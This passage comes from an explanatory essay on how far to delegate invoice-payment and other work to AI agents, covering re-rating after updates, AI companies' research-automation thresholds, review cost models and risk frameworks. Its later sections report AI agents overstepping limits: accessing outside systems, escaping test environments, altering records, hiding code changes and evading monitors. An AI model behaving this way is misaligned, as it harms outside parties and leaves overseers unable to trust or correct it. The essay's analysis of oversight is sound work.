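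Their numerical example fits the building firm's dispute with its plumber. Suppose the software decides how many days to hold each payment. The clerk knows who the supplier is, but the software has only the contents of the documents. The right hold is always 40 days for the plumber's invoices, which are a quarter of the total, and 0, 8 or 40 days for the others, depending on the documents. The error is the squared difference in days between the decision and the right answer, averaged over all invoices.

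| Who decides | Error alone, on all invoices | Error when the clerk keeps the plumber's invoices |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk | 204 | Not applicable |
| Software designed for all invoices | 202 | 54.5 |
| Software designed for all except the plumber's | 268 | 5.3 |

Software designed for all invoices has to allow for the plumber's, but it can't recognise which ones are his, so it holds everyone else's payments too long. The specialised software isn't designed for his invoices and would handle them very badly, but it never receives them. A buyer who compared the two products on a random sample of all invoices would wrongly choose the general one.

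Greenwood and colleagues prove that designing the best delegate is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case efficiently. A developer can instead build a machine, see which cases people give it, redesign it for those cases and repeat. This often worked quite well in the paper's simulations, but it does not always find the best design.

They also assume that people know where the machine does better than they do. A clerk who gets this wrong will send the specialised software invoices it was never designed for. In this example, the specialised software remains the better choice until the clerk hands over about 43 percent of the plumber's invoices, but a new clerk who had never heard of the dispute would hand over all of them.

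## Improvement: how the machine learns and when it must be rated again

A rating applies to the version of the software that the firm tested. If the invoice office tests its software in March, by June the supplier may have replaced the model, the software may have learned from the clerk's corrections, and a foreman may have told it to stop querying the brick merchant. Liu and colleagues rightly advise reassessing an agent after any such change, but a firm that repeated every test each time would have little time for other work. How much of the old rating still holds depends on the kind of change.

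### Four routes to change

| Route | Who starts it | Who can inspect it | Does the earlier rating hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | The supplier, sometimes without notice | Mainly the supplier, since the firm sees only release notes and behaviour | No, until the firm repeats its tests |
| Someone retrains the model on the firm's data | The firm, or the supplier on its behalf | The firm can read the examples, but not what the model learned from them | Only until the next retraining |
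| The software gathers memories or instructions in use | Anyone who uses it, or the software itself | Usually anyone with access, because the software stores them as text | Yes, for work the new entries do not affect |
| The system changes its own code or training | The system, within limits that people set | Engineers, if the system logs its changes and they can keep up | No, unless the new version passes tests that the system cannot alter |

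A supplier's update usually makes a model better on average, but it can make the model worse at a particular firm's task. OpenAI's Astra models, for example, guessed less often in one release and more often in a later one. A firm that relied on the model to stop when unsure would have needed to test both releases.

Retraining the software on the firm's own data carries over the faults in the firm's oversight. Suppose the clerk lets through 17 of the 20 bad payments each week, as in the earlier example. If the supplier treats every approved payment as correct, the software learns from 17 bad payments marked "right" and three marked "wrong". It may then become more confident in approving payments it should stop.

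Memories are the easiest changes to inspect and probably the easiest to overlook, because each one is small. The foreman meant his remark about the brick merchant to apply to one late delivery, but the software may apply it for years. An outsider could add an entry, for instance by printing a line on an invoice that tells the software to use a new bank account. The clerk can delete such an entry in seconds, but has to read the list to find it.

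A system that changes its own code could rewrite its matching rules every night to send fewer invoices to the clerk. An engineer might check one night's changes but not a year of them. If the system can also edit the tests, passing them proves very little.

### Why scales treat improvement in opposite ways

Improvement is one of Roetzer's four variables, and more of it is better on his scale. The Marketing AI Institute tells buyers to consider how a product's level may change as they invest in it and the vendor uses data to make it smarter. For example, an editor who corrects the newsletter software all spring hopes it will make fewer mistakes by autumn.

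AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle severe risks, treat one kind of improvement as a danger. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the ability to automate research is a threshold that calls for stronger safeguards, and the company's tests focus on AI research. The concern is that automating AI research alone could speed up progress so much that the other dangers the company lists, such as help with making biological weapons, would arrive very quickly.

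These two views are compatible. Newsletter software that gets better at choosing a send time still does the same job, and the editor can compare this month's results with last month's. A model that gets better at AI research helps to build the next model, which may be better at everything, including research. People may also rely on the model to check its successor. Anthropic warns that AI systems might by then do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments and could manipulate the evidence.

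A scale should rate how fast a machine improves separately from who controls the changes, rather than combining them in a single rating for improvement. Fast learning is welcome when people decide which version to use and have time to test it.

### The companies' thresholds

Either of two developments would meet Anthropic's threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). The second is an observed or expected doubling of the pace of AI progress, relative to both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so hiring more staff or buying more chips would not count. The trend must also look likely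 to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together make a ninefold gain. Because such gains multiply, a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 each set two thresholds.

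| Framework | Threshold | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Replacement of all its researchers, or double the pace of progress | Ambitious security research, logging and monitoring of critical AI development, alignment assessments, and reports with outside review |
| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
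| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that is improving AI, at about the same total cost | Stronger security still |

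Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, so anyone relying on the 2025 thresholds should look for later ones.

The thresholds are far apart. A company that doubled its pace could meet Anthropic's threshold and still be well short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's "Critical" level. Google DeepMind uses the word "substantially" and gives no number. Only OpenAI's "Critical" level calls for a halt. Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

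*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic told investors that its threshold had been met. The company said it based this conclusion on what it expects of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because a company's pace of progress can meet the threshold before any single model does.

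Outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

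The threshold may have been crossed earlier without anyone being sure of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed it, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not been crossed by then. He also reports that Anthropic has admitted to noticing a significant acceleration in the past only after it had happened. Benchmarks measure finished models, so they reveal faster progress only after the research behind it is over. This is a good reason to let expectations count, although forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that measurement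 is not getting easier either.

According to Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, before people let AIs build their own successors, the AIs must not be scheming against them and must do good work on problems where nobody can easily check the answer. The hope is that AIs that start out good enough would make each new generation more trustworthy. The essay says it is unclear how easy that starting point is to reach, and mostly assumes that someone has dealt with scheming separately. It recommends handing over to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires, since more capable ones are harder to oversee. People could also defer on some tasks while keeping control of others, which a delegation scale already allows.

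### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical software in advance. To get this approval, the maker submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the product. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI software in December 2024.

A plan has three parts. The maker first describes the changes it intends to make. It then explains how it will make each one, including what data it will use, how it will retrain the software, what results the new version must achieve and how users will learn of the update. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

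For software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, for example, the plan might allow the maker to retrain it on images from new scanners. The maker could then release the new version without another application, but only if it finds at least as many bleeds as the old version and raises no more false alarms on a separate set of scans.

Using the same software to look for tumours would need a new review, because that changes what the device is for. Any other change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness would generally need one too. Most revisions of the plan itself would also need a new review, because otherwise a maker could get approval for a cautious plan and then loosen it.

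The weakness is that the maker runs the tests, and the FDA does not review each result before release. Still, the maker has to set the pass mark before it knows how the new version performs. An invoice office could likewise agree with its supplier in advance that updates may improve how the software reads documents but may not give it any new control over the bank account.

### Waiting periods

A plan of this kind suits changes that someone can describe beforehand. Nobody can list in advance everything a new frontier model will be able to do, so Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He calls this an experiment, and proposes that legislation start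 with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. Separately, Anthropic has delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) objects that 14 days is far too short. Even if six more generations of models separate the present from a loss of control, and nothing happens during the waits, the waits would add only 6 × 14 = 84 days. He also thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do, and he criticises Amodei for not adopting the longer wait unilaterally. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) links the gap between the two waits to investor pressure to keep up in the race.

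The real delay may be even shorter, because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives similar figures for earlier milestones:

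| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from wide ranges, and the figures for the longer wait are based on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland's estimates and those of Gould and Bostock are not independent, since both rely on modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. But in both sets of estimates, the waits are well short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei had earlier argued could greatly reduce the risk.

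Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones, and would prefer to pause AI research while seeking an international agreement. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. They disagree mostly about how long it will take to learn to build powerful AI safely, and no one has a good way to measure that.

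The waits look more useful for testing than for slowing development. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, by annawang (2026), proposes a wait that starts at 10 days and may rise to 90. The wait begins when the developer files a fingerprint of the model's exact weights with an auditor, and until it ends the developer may use that version only for safety testing. An auditor could exempt one named version in an emergency. The rule compares each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so a developer could not avoid it by improving in many small steps. annawang also expects some problems, such as those that emerge over long tasks or among many agents, to need longer waits.

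### Re-rating after a model update

After any change to its software, an invoice office could cancel the software's rating for every task the change could affect. The new version would have no power to pay invoices until it had passed the tests required of the old version for that power. If the change added a new kind of access, the office would rate the software as if it had just bought it.

Suppose the machine's supplier switches to a newer model and promises that the clerk will get fewer questions. The office lets the current version pay about 360 invoices a day from regular suppliers because it completed 300 trials without an error, which is evidence that its error rate is below 1 percent. The office kept the right answers for those trials and kept the test invoices out of any retraining, so it can test the new version on the same 300 invoices at almost no cost.

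| On the same 300 invoices | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Paid correctly | 260 | 286 |
| Paid wrongly | 0 | 2 |
| Referred to the clerk | 40 | 12 |

The new version refers 28 fewer invoices to the clerk, which saves 84 minutes at three minutes each. But it paid two invoices that had no delivery note, on the assumption that the goods had arrived. If a wrong payment costs £90, those two cost £180, which is more than the time saved is worth unless the clerk earns at least about £129 an hour. Two failures also raise the upper bound on the error rate to about 6.3/300, or 2.1 percent, so the new version does not qualify.

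The office could add a check outside the model that blocks any payment without a delivery note. The office still could not discard the two failures and count the other 298 trials as a clean record, because it chose the check after seeing which trials failed. It needs to test the new version on fresh invoices. The clerk already audits 40 payments a day, so the new version can process copies of those invoices while the old one continues to make the payments. After eight working days, the new version will have processed 320 invoices. If it makes no mistakes, it qualifies to pay regular suppliers when there is a delivery note on file.

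This works only if the supplier keeps the old version running for those eight days. Otherwise the clerk would have to check 360 payments a day by hand, which would take 18 hours, or the office would have to trust a version it has not rated. The right to postpone an update is therefore worth having in the contract.

Frequent updates make the test less reliable, because a version that gets exactly 1 percent of payments wrong has about a 5 percent chance of passing. If the supplier released 12 such versions in a year, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 45 percent. The clerk should therefore keep auditing 40 payments a day after the new version takes over.

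## Risk: what a wrong or misaligned action would cost

An office that regularly audits its software knows roughly how often the software makes mistakes, but not how much they matter. That also depends on how much harm each mistake does (severity), how far the harm spreads (reach), how reversible it is, and how likely someone is to notice while people can still undo it (detection in time).

The invented figures below compare two mistakes by invoice software. In the first, the software pays a regular supplier twice. In the second, it accepts a forged notice of new bank details and sends the supplier's payments to a fraudster until the supplier complains.

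| Component | Double payment | Forged bank details |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, per invoice | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Severity, per payment | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Reach | 1 payment | 4 payments |
| Reversibility, if someone notices in time | 100% | 50% |
| Chance of detection in time | 95% | 10% |
| Expected loss per invoice | 20 cents | 15 cents |

The last row comes from this formula:

expected loss = likelihood × severity × reach × (1 − detection in time × reversibility)

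A firm that looked only at error rates would ignore the forgery, which is a hundred times rarer but costs the firm three-quarters as much when averaged over all invoices.

Reversibility is easy to overestimate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats external impact as a separate problem because restoring a system does not undo every consequence. For example, restoring a supplier list from last night's backup does not recover money already paid to a fraudster.

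### How TrustX ARC rates risk

TrustX ARC, the agent risk framework by Liu and colleagues, scores an agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on each of twelve dimensions. Seven of them correspond at least loosely to the components above.

| Component | ARC dimensions | A score of 1 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | None | | |
| Severity | Data sensitivity; action authority | Public data; read-only or advisory | Regulated data; full power to execute transactions |
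| Reach | Blast radius; system reach | One user; one internal system | The whole enterprise or the public; third-party systems |
| Reversibility | Reversibility; temporal coupling | Fully reversible; isolated actions | Irreversible or cascading; continuous feedback loops |
| Detection in time | Autonomy, indirectly | A person in the loop for every action | No real-time oversight |

The other five dimensions cover how widely the agent's decisions apply, how long its memory lasts, whether it controls other agents, and how data could accumulate or leak.

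A score of 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the high-risk tier, and so does Level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user only observes. An agent that scores 1 on every dimension is low risk, and anything in between is medium. ARC also averages the scores, but the average never changes the tier, although Liu and colleagues say it helps to separate low from medium risk. The average can rise above 1 only if some dimension scores at least 2, which already rules out the low tier.

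An agent's risk tier determines which controls it needs. For example, low-risk agents need documentation and audit logs, and medium-risk agents need a kill switch and closer monitoring. High-risk agents need third-party validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and may also need the board's approval before deployment.

Liu and colleagues argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset one high-risk property. They expect the complaint that this is too strict, and mention ambient voice technology in Britain's National Health Service, which went ahead despite high-risk features and made clinical work much more efficient. The rule is good for a warning system, since an agent's short memory doesn't make an irreversible action any safer. It is less useful for deciding how much to check, because four of the seven typical agents they score end up in the top tier, including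 one that only advises people but handles regulated data.

Liu and colleagues give their typical payment agent a medium rating, which looks too low. They describe agents of this type as executing purchases and payments, but give them a 1 for action authority, which the rubric defines as read-only or advisory. They also score the agent's actions as fully reversible. An invoice agent that sends money would get a 3 for action authority and belong in the high tier. They do say that medium is arguably the lowest defensible tier for a customer-facing transaction agent, and that users should score their own system rather than rely on its type.

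ARC has no rating for likelihood, so software that gets one payment in 50 wrong can receive the same scores as software that gets one in 50,000 wrong. To tell them apart, a firm has to estimate each one's error rate from trials.

### Choosing the machine's role

Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, use risk to choose what kind of help a machine should give. They rate a task's risk and its complexity, each in three steps, and assign one of three roles. An autonomous machine does the task with little supervision, and an assistive one shares it with a person. An adversarial machine looks for faults in a decision that a person is making. Their examples fill the grid roughly like this:

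| | Low complexity | Moderate complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | Approving routine time off: the machine decides | Standard reports: the machine writes, a person checks periodically | Brainstorming: the machine suggests, a person refines |
| **Intermediate risk** | Basic financial transactions: the machine assists, with safeguards and human oversight | Inspecting infrastructure: the machine spots patterns, a person oversees | Marketing strategy: the machine proposes options, a person decides |
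| **High risk** | Dispensing medication: partial automation under strict oversight | Financial auditing: the machine flags anomalies, a person judges them | Medical diagnosis: a person leads, the machine challenges |

Risk in this scheme means the consequences of an error, including whether people can easily reverse it. The scheme accounts for the likelihood of an error only through complexity, on the reasonable assumption that machines get harder tasks wrong more often.

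The adversarial role is the most distinctive part of the framework. In the invoice office, software in this role would wait for the clerk to decide about a new supplier, then flag that the supplier's address belongs to a mailbox shop.

However, adding a person does not always improve the result. Afroogh and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and others, which found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Working together improved results by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI, but worsened them by 0.54 where the AI was better. Neither risk nor complexity captures the harm done when a clerk overrides software that was right.

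The framework is also inconsistent about its middle row. Afroogh and colleagues advise against using AI at all for patients of intermediate risk whose cases are very uncertain, but elsewhere they say that leaving AI out entirely is never justified. They acknowledge that the framework still needs validation in specific fields. The office can learn from the grid that payments need some human oversight, but not whether to check 200 of them or all 1,000.

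### When a review is worth its cost

A simple cost model can answer that question:

total cost = review cost + undetected errors × cost per error

Suppose a firm receives 1,000 invoices and its software gets 20 of them wrong. Reviewing an invoice costs $3, and reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors in the invoices they check. The software also gives each invoice a confidence score, and the 200 invoices with the lowest scores contain 14 of the 20 errors.

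If nobody reviews anything, all 20 errors get through. If the firm reviews everything, four do. If it reviews only the 200 least certain invoices, the reviewers miss an average of 2.8 of the 14 errors among them and never see the other six, so 8.8 get through on average.

| What the firm reviews | Review cost | Undetected errors | Total at $20 an error | Total at $200 an error | Total at $20,000 an error |
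|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 20 | **$400** | $4,000 | $400,000 |
| All 1,000 | $3,000 | 4 | $3,080 | $3,800 | **$83,000** |
| The 200 least certain | $600 | 8.8 | $776 | **$2,360** | $176,600 |

The firm should review no invoices if an error costs less than about $54, the 200 doubtful invoices if it costs between $54 and $500, and every invoice if it costs more than $500.

These thresholds follow from a rule for a single invoice, which is worth reviewing if

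chance of an error × catch rate × cost per error > cost of the review

If an error costs $200, reviewing one of the doubtful invoices costs $3 and saves an average of $11.20 (7% × 80% × $200). Reviewing one of the others saves an average of $1.20, because only six of those 800 are wrong.

Even the best of the three options may cost too much. If each error costs $20,000, the four errors that full review misses cost $80,000. A second reviewer who also caught 80 percent of errors, independently of the first, would cut the total to $22,000. If that is still too much, the firm should not let the software make these payments.

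The rule also shows that when invoices differ in size, uncertainty alone should not decide which ones to review. A $50,000 payment with a 1 percent chance of error should be reviewed before a $50 payment with a 20 percent chance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accordingly leaves low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and sends people any action that is high-impact, irreversible, external or novel, or that the system is unsure about. It also sets a maximum load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds that limit, the organisation has to slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers.

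### How the figures can go wrong

Most of the saving from selective review depends on the software's confidence scores being lower for invoices it is more likely to get wrong. If the scores were unrelated to errors, the 200 reviewed invoices would contain about four errors instead of 14. At $200 an error, the total cost would be $3,960, barely less than with no review.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 points. To reach 76 percent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent. The most likely explanation is that the second was better at identifying its own doubtful cases. *Does Confidence-Gating Work?*, a small study, found that whether confidence-gating worked varied with the subject area, so a firm should check how many of the known errors in its own invoices fall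 among the cases the system marks as doubtful.

The catch rate of 80 percent may also be too high. At $200 an error, full review is worth doing only if reviewers catch at least 75 percent of errors, and reviewing the doubtful 200 only if they catch at least 21 percent. The testers in Anthropic's coding study refused only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. If reviewers caught errors at that rate, both kinds of review would cost more than no review.

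A better display does not necessarily make people more accurate at checking an agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people doing this. With the existing display, which listed every step, participants missed small errors that had large effects. A new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions let them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. In the cost model, such a display would reduce the $3 but not change the 80 percent.

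The model also leaves out false alarms. Suppose reviewers wrongly block 1 percent of the correct invoices they see, and each wrongly blocked invoice costs $30 in late fees. At $200 an error, full review then costs about $4,094, more than reviewing nothing, while the cost of the selective policy rises only to about $2,416.

AI can make review cheaper, but AI reviewers may not be selective about what they check. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed financial figures in drafts written by another AI, after being told how common errors were. In nearly every review, it checked either all the figures or none, and it switched between the two near the point where checking and not checking would cost the same. All-or-nothing checking is sensible if every figure is equally likely to be wrong, but it gives up the savings from checking only the doubtful ones.

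The same experiment compared a cheaper model plus a reviewer with the stronger model working alone. Neither let an error through in 20 tests, but the pair cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long. A firm considering paying for reviews should therefore also price a stronger model.

AI companies already closely review only a tiny fraction of their own agents' work. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitoring systems flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them, or no more than about one in a million of all transcripts. At OpenAI, between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of internal coding runs went to further review. Reading everything would be impossible at this scale, and most of it is presumably harmless. But catching a wrong or misaligned action now depends almost entirely on the flagging software, because a person is very unlikely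 to come across anything it misses.

### The least review that meets a quality target

Many organisations cannot put a price on an error but can say how often they will tolerate one. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) formalises this case as the problem of finding the least oversight that still meets a quality target.

Let q be the share of results the machine gets right alone, c the share of errors that a reviewer catches, and k the share of results that somebody reviews. The quality the organisation delivers is then

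q + (1 − q) × c × k

To reach a target t, it has to review at least this share:

k = (t − q) ÷ ((1 − q) × c)

The invoice software has q = 0.98 and its reviewers have c = 0.8, so a target of 99 percent requires them to review 62.5 percent of invoices (0.01 ÷ 0.016). Reviewing every invoice would achieve only 99.6 percent. If the firm needs 99.9 percent, Azevedo advises against delegating under the present design. The firm would need better software or better reviewers, or it would have to split off a part of the task that the software can handle.

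Azevedo writes that an organisation below this minimum will miss its target however it allocates the work. That is true only if errors are equally likely everywhere. Reviewing the 200 least certain of 1,000 invoices leaves 8.8 errors, which meets the 99 percent target. The formula therefore overstates the minimum when checks are well chosen, though it is correct for random checks.

The paper is most useful on what it calls "masking", where corrections hide how well the machine performs. Suppose the software's errors rise from 20 to 40 per 1,000 invoices. If the firm reviews every invoice, the errors it misses rise from four to eight. A manager who sees only the finished payments might not notice four more bad ones, even though the software is making 20 more mistakes. Azevedo recommends recording results before and after correction, and using only the uncorrected results to decide whether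 to extend the machine's authority.

Azevedo also estimates how long a system can run before someone must intervene:

time = (best achievable quality − target − allowance for complexity) ÷ loss of quality per month

With full review, the invoice office is 0.6 percentage points above its 99 percent target. If new invoice layouts reduced the delivered quality by 0.1 points a month, and the work was simple enough to need no allowance, that margin would last six months. In Azevedo's simulations the formula overestimated the time by about 20 percent, so it would be safer to plan for five months.

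The paper also derives how much work to delegate under supervision for each kind of task, and this result is harder to accept. The amount peaks for tasks the machine gets right about 75 percent of the time. Before any caps, the machine would be given less than a third as much work on a task it gets right 99 percent of the time. Azevedo explains that reviewers rarely find errors in such work, which is a good reason to assign the reviewers to other tasks but not to delegate less to the machine.

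The theory also counts every error equally, so a $20 mistake and a $20,000 mistake lower the quality score by the same amount. An office could handle this by setting separate targets for small and large payments.

Azevedo tested the theory mainly on simulations built from its own assumptions, including that errors occur independently, that reviewers always catch the same share of them, and that the machine does not adapt to the reviewers. The simple cost model relies on much the same assumptions.

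### Why misaligned actions break the model

A misaligned system may make the same error many times at once. Suppose software that handles 1,000 invoices a month pays them all correctly in 49 months out of 50, but in the other month follows a bad rule and pays them all wrongly. At $200 per error, the average loss is $4,000 a month, the same as if it made 20 errors every month. But the firm loses nothing for years and then loses $200,000 in one month, which might bankrupt it.

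A single bad rule also changes the catch rate. If reviewers recognise the rule, they can stop the whole run after a few invoices. If the software's explanation for it convinces them once, it will probably convince them every time, and the catch rate will fall from 80 percent to zero. Azevedo's simulations contain a mild version of this problem. When several steps depended on one source, average quality hardly changed, but quality fell by 29 percent whenever that source failed.

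Real incidents in 2026 had the same pattern. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One incident consisted of four runs of the same test, and in all four the model attacked the same real target. The runs did not coordinate, but they were not independent trials because each put the same model in the same misleading situation.

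Agents can also act together. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) summarises a report in which OpenAI described agents that left restricted test environments, collaborated with other agents and tampered with company systems. This ended in a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI software. When one agent checks another, the cost model's catch rate holds only if the two do not cooperate in this way.

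#### Concealed errors

A machine that hides an error changes both the catch rate and the ranking. If the invoice software reported complete certainty that all 20 bad payments were correct, a review of the 200 least certain invoices would catch none of them. The firm would spend $600 on reviews and still lose $4,000.

In simulations, Anthropic has found agents altering records, hiding a change to code and mislabelling a transcript. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues real cases and scores each for overreach and deception. In 25 of them the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. However, an agent that hid its actions completely would probably not be in the catalogue.

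An action can escape notice without any attempt to hide it. Anthropic found no concealment in its four incidents, but when it later tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, they missed the most serious case because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

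In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe their targets were part of the exercise. That would make them wrong actions rather than misaligned ones. By September it had concluded that the models were misaligned, because they interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and pursued the task recklessly. A firm that records accuracy and alignment errors separately should expect to reclassify some of them.

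#### Actions outside the task

The cost model covers errors in invoices, and a reviewer who checks invoices will find only those. If the software also changed a supplier's records on another company's website, the payment might still be correct. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing finished results and must supervise agents while they work. This is clearly true for actions outside the task, because the finished result may contain no trace of them.

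Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from October in which Claude worked around restrictions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, and submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. The company judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents, but some of the people affected had no part in the work and no say in how much risk was acceptable. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had also gone beyond the intended boundaries in tests by two outside partners.

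It is hard to estimate the likelihood of harm from these disclosures. Many of the incidents occurred in tests with the usual safeguards removed, and Anthropic thinks the worst behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But in a simulated version of its most serious incident, the model involved took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. The chance of harm can therefore be tiny across all uses but very high in one situation. The firm would need to know how often that situation will arise, and Anthropic had not anticipated this one.

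Detection was slow even at companies with large safety teams. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January but was found only in August, after a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. An invoice office that has two days to recall a payment should not count on noticing an unfamiliar kind of error in time.

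#### Limiting the worst case

A firm can extend the cost model with a rough allowance for such actions:

extra cost = chance of an action outside the task × largest loss the machine's access permits

Suppose the software has access to an account holding $5 million. If the chance of losing it all is 1 in 10,000 for each batch of 1,000 invoices, the allowance is $500. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the allowance is $5,000, more than twice the $2,360 that the firm was trying to minimise. The firm could not distinguish between these two chances with a trial of reasonable length.

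The largest loss is much easier to control. If the firm moves the software to an account that never holds more than $50,000, the allowance falls to $50 even at the higher chance. An account limit doesn't protect outsiders whose systems the software might reach, so the firm should also restrict its network access. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

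## Preference: which tasks people want to keep

People may want to keep a task even if a machine would do it accurately, pursue the right aim and have no power to do much damage. Suppose the building firm must tell a small subcontractor that his payment will be a week late. Software could send him a courteous message in seconds. But the subcontractor may want to hear it from a person he can argue with, and the director may feel that whoever delays a payment should answer for it. The clerk may enjoy talking to suppliers, or may want to stay good at calming an angry one. Better software would not remove any of these reasons. These people's preferences can also conflict. For example, the clerk may dread making the call that the subcontractor wants.

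### A survey of 100 tasks

Lubars and Tan surveyed such preferences in 2019. They collected 100 tasks from research papers, the media and everyday life, from diagnosing cancer to breaking up with a partner. They recruited about 1,000 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and asked each about one task. Half imagined doing the task themselves, and half imagined asking someone else to do it.

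Respondents rated statements about four factors, then chose one of the four degrees of delegation, from the person working alone (1) to the AI working alone (4). For each factor, the table gives the strongest correlation between one of its statements and the degree chosen.

| Factor | What the statements covered | Own tasks | Someone else's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Enjoyment, wish to master the task, its value | −0.13 (not significant) | Not asked |
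| Difficulty | Social skill, creativity, effort, expertise, confidence in the person | −0.30 | −0.29 |
| Risk | Accountability, uncertainty, impact of failure | Not significant | −0.14 (not significant) |
| Trust | The AI's ability, its fit with the person's interests and values, the need for explanations | 0.52 | 0.59 |

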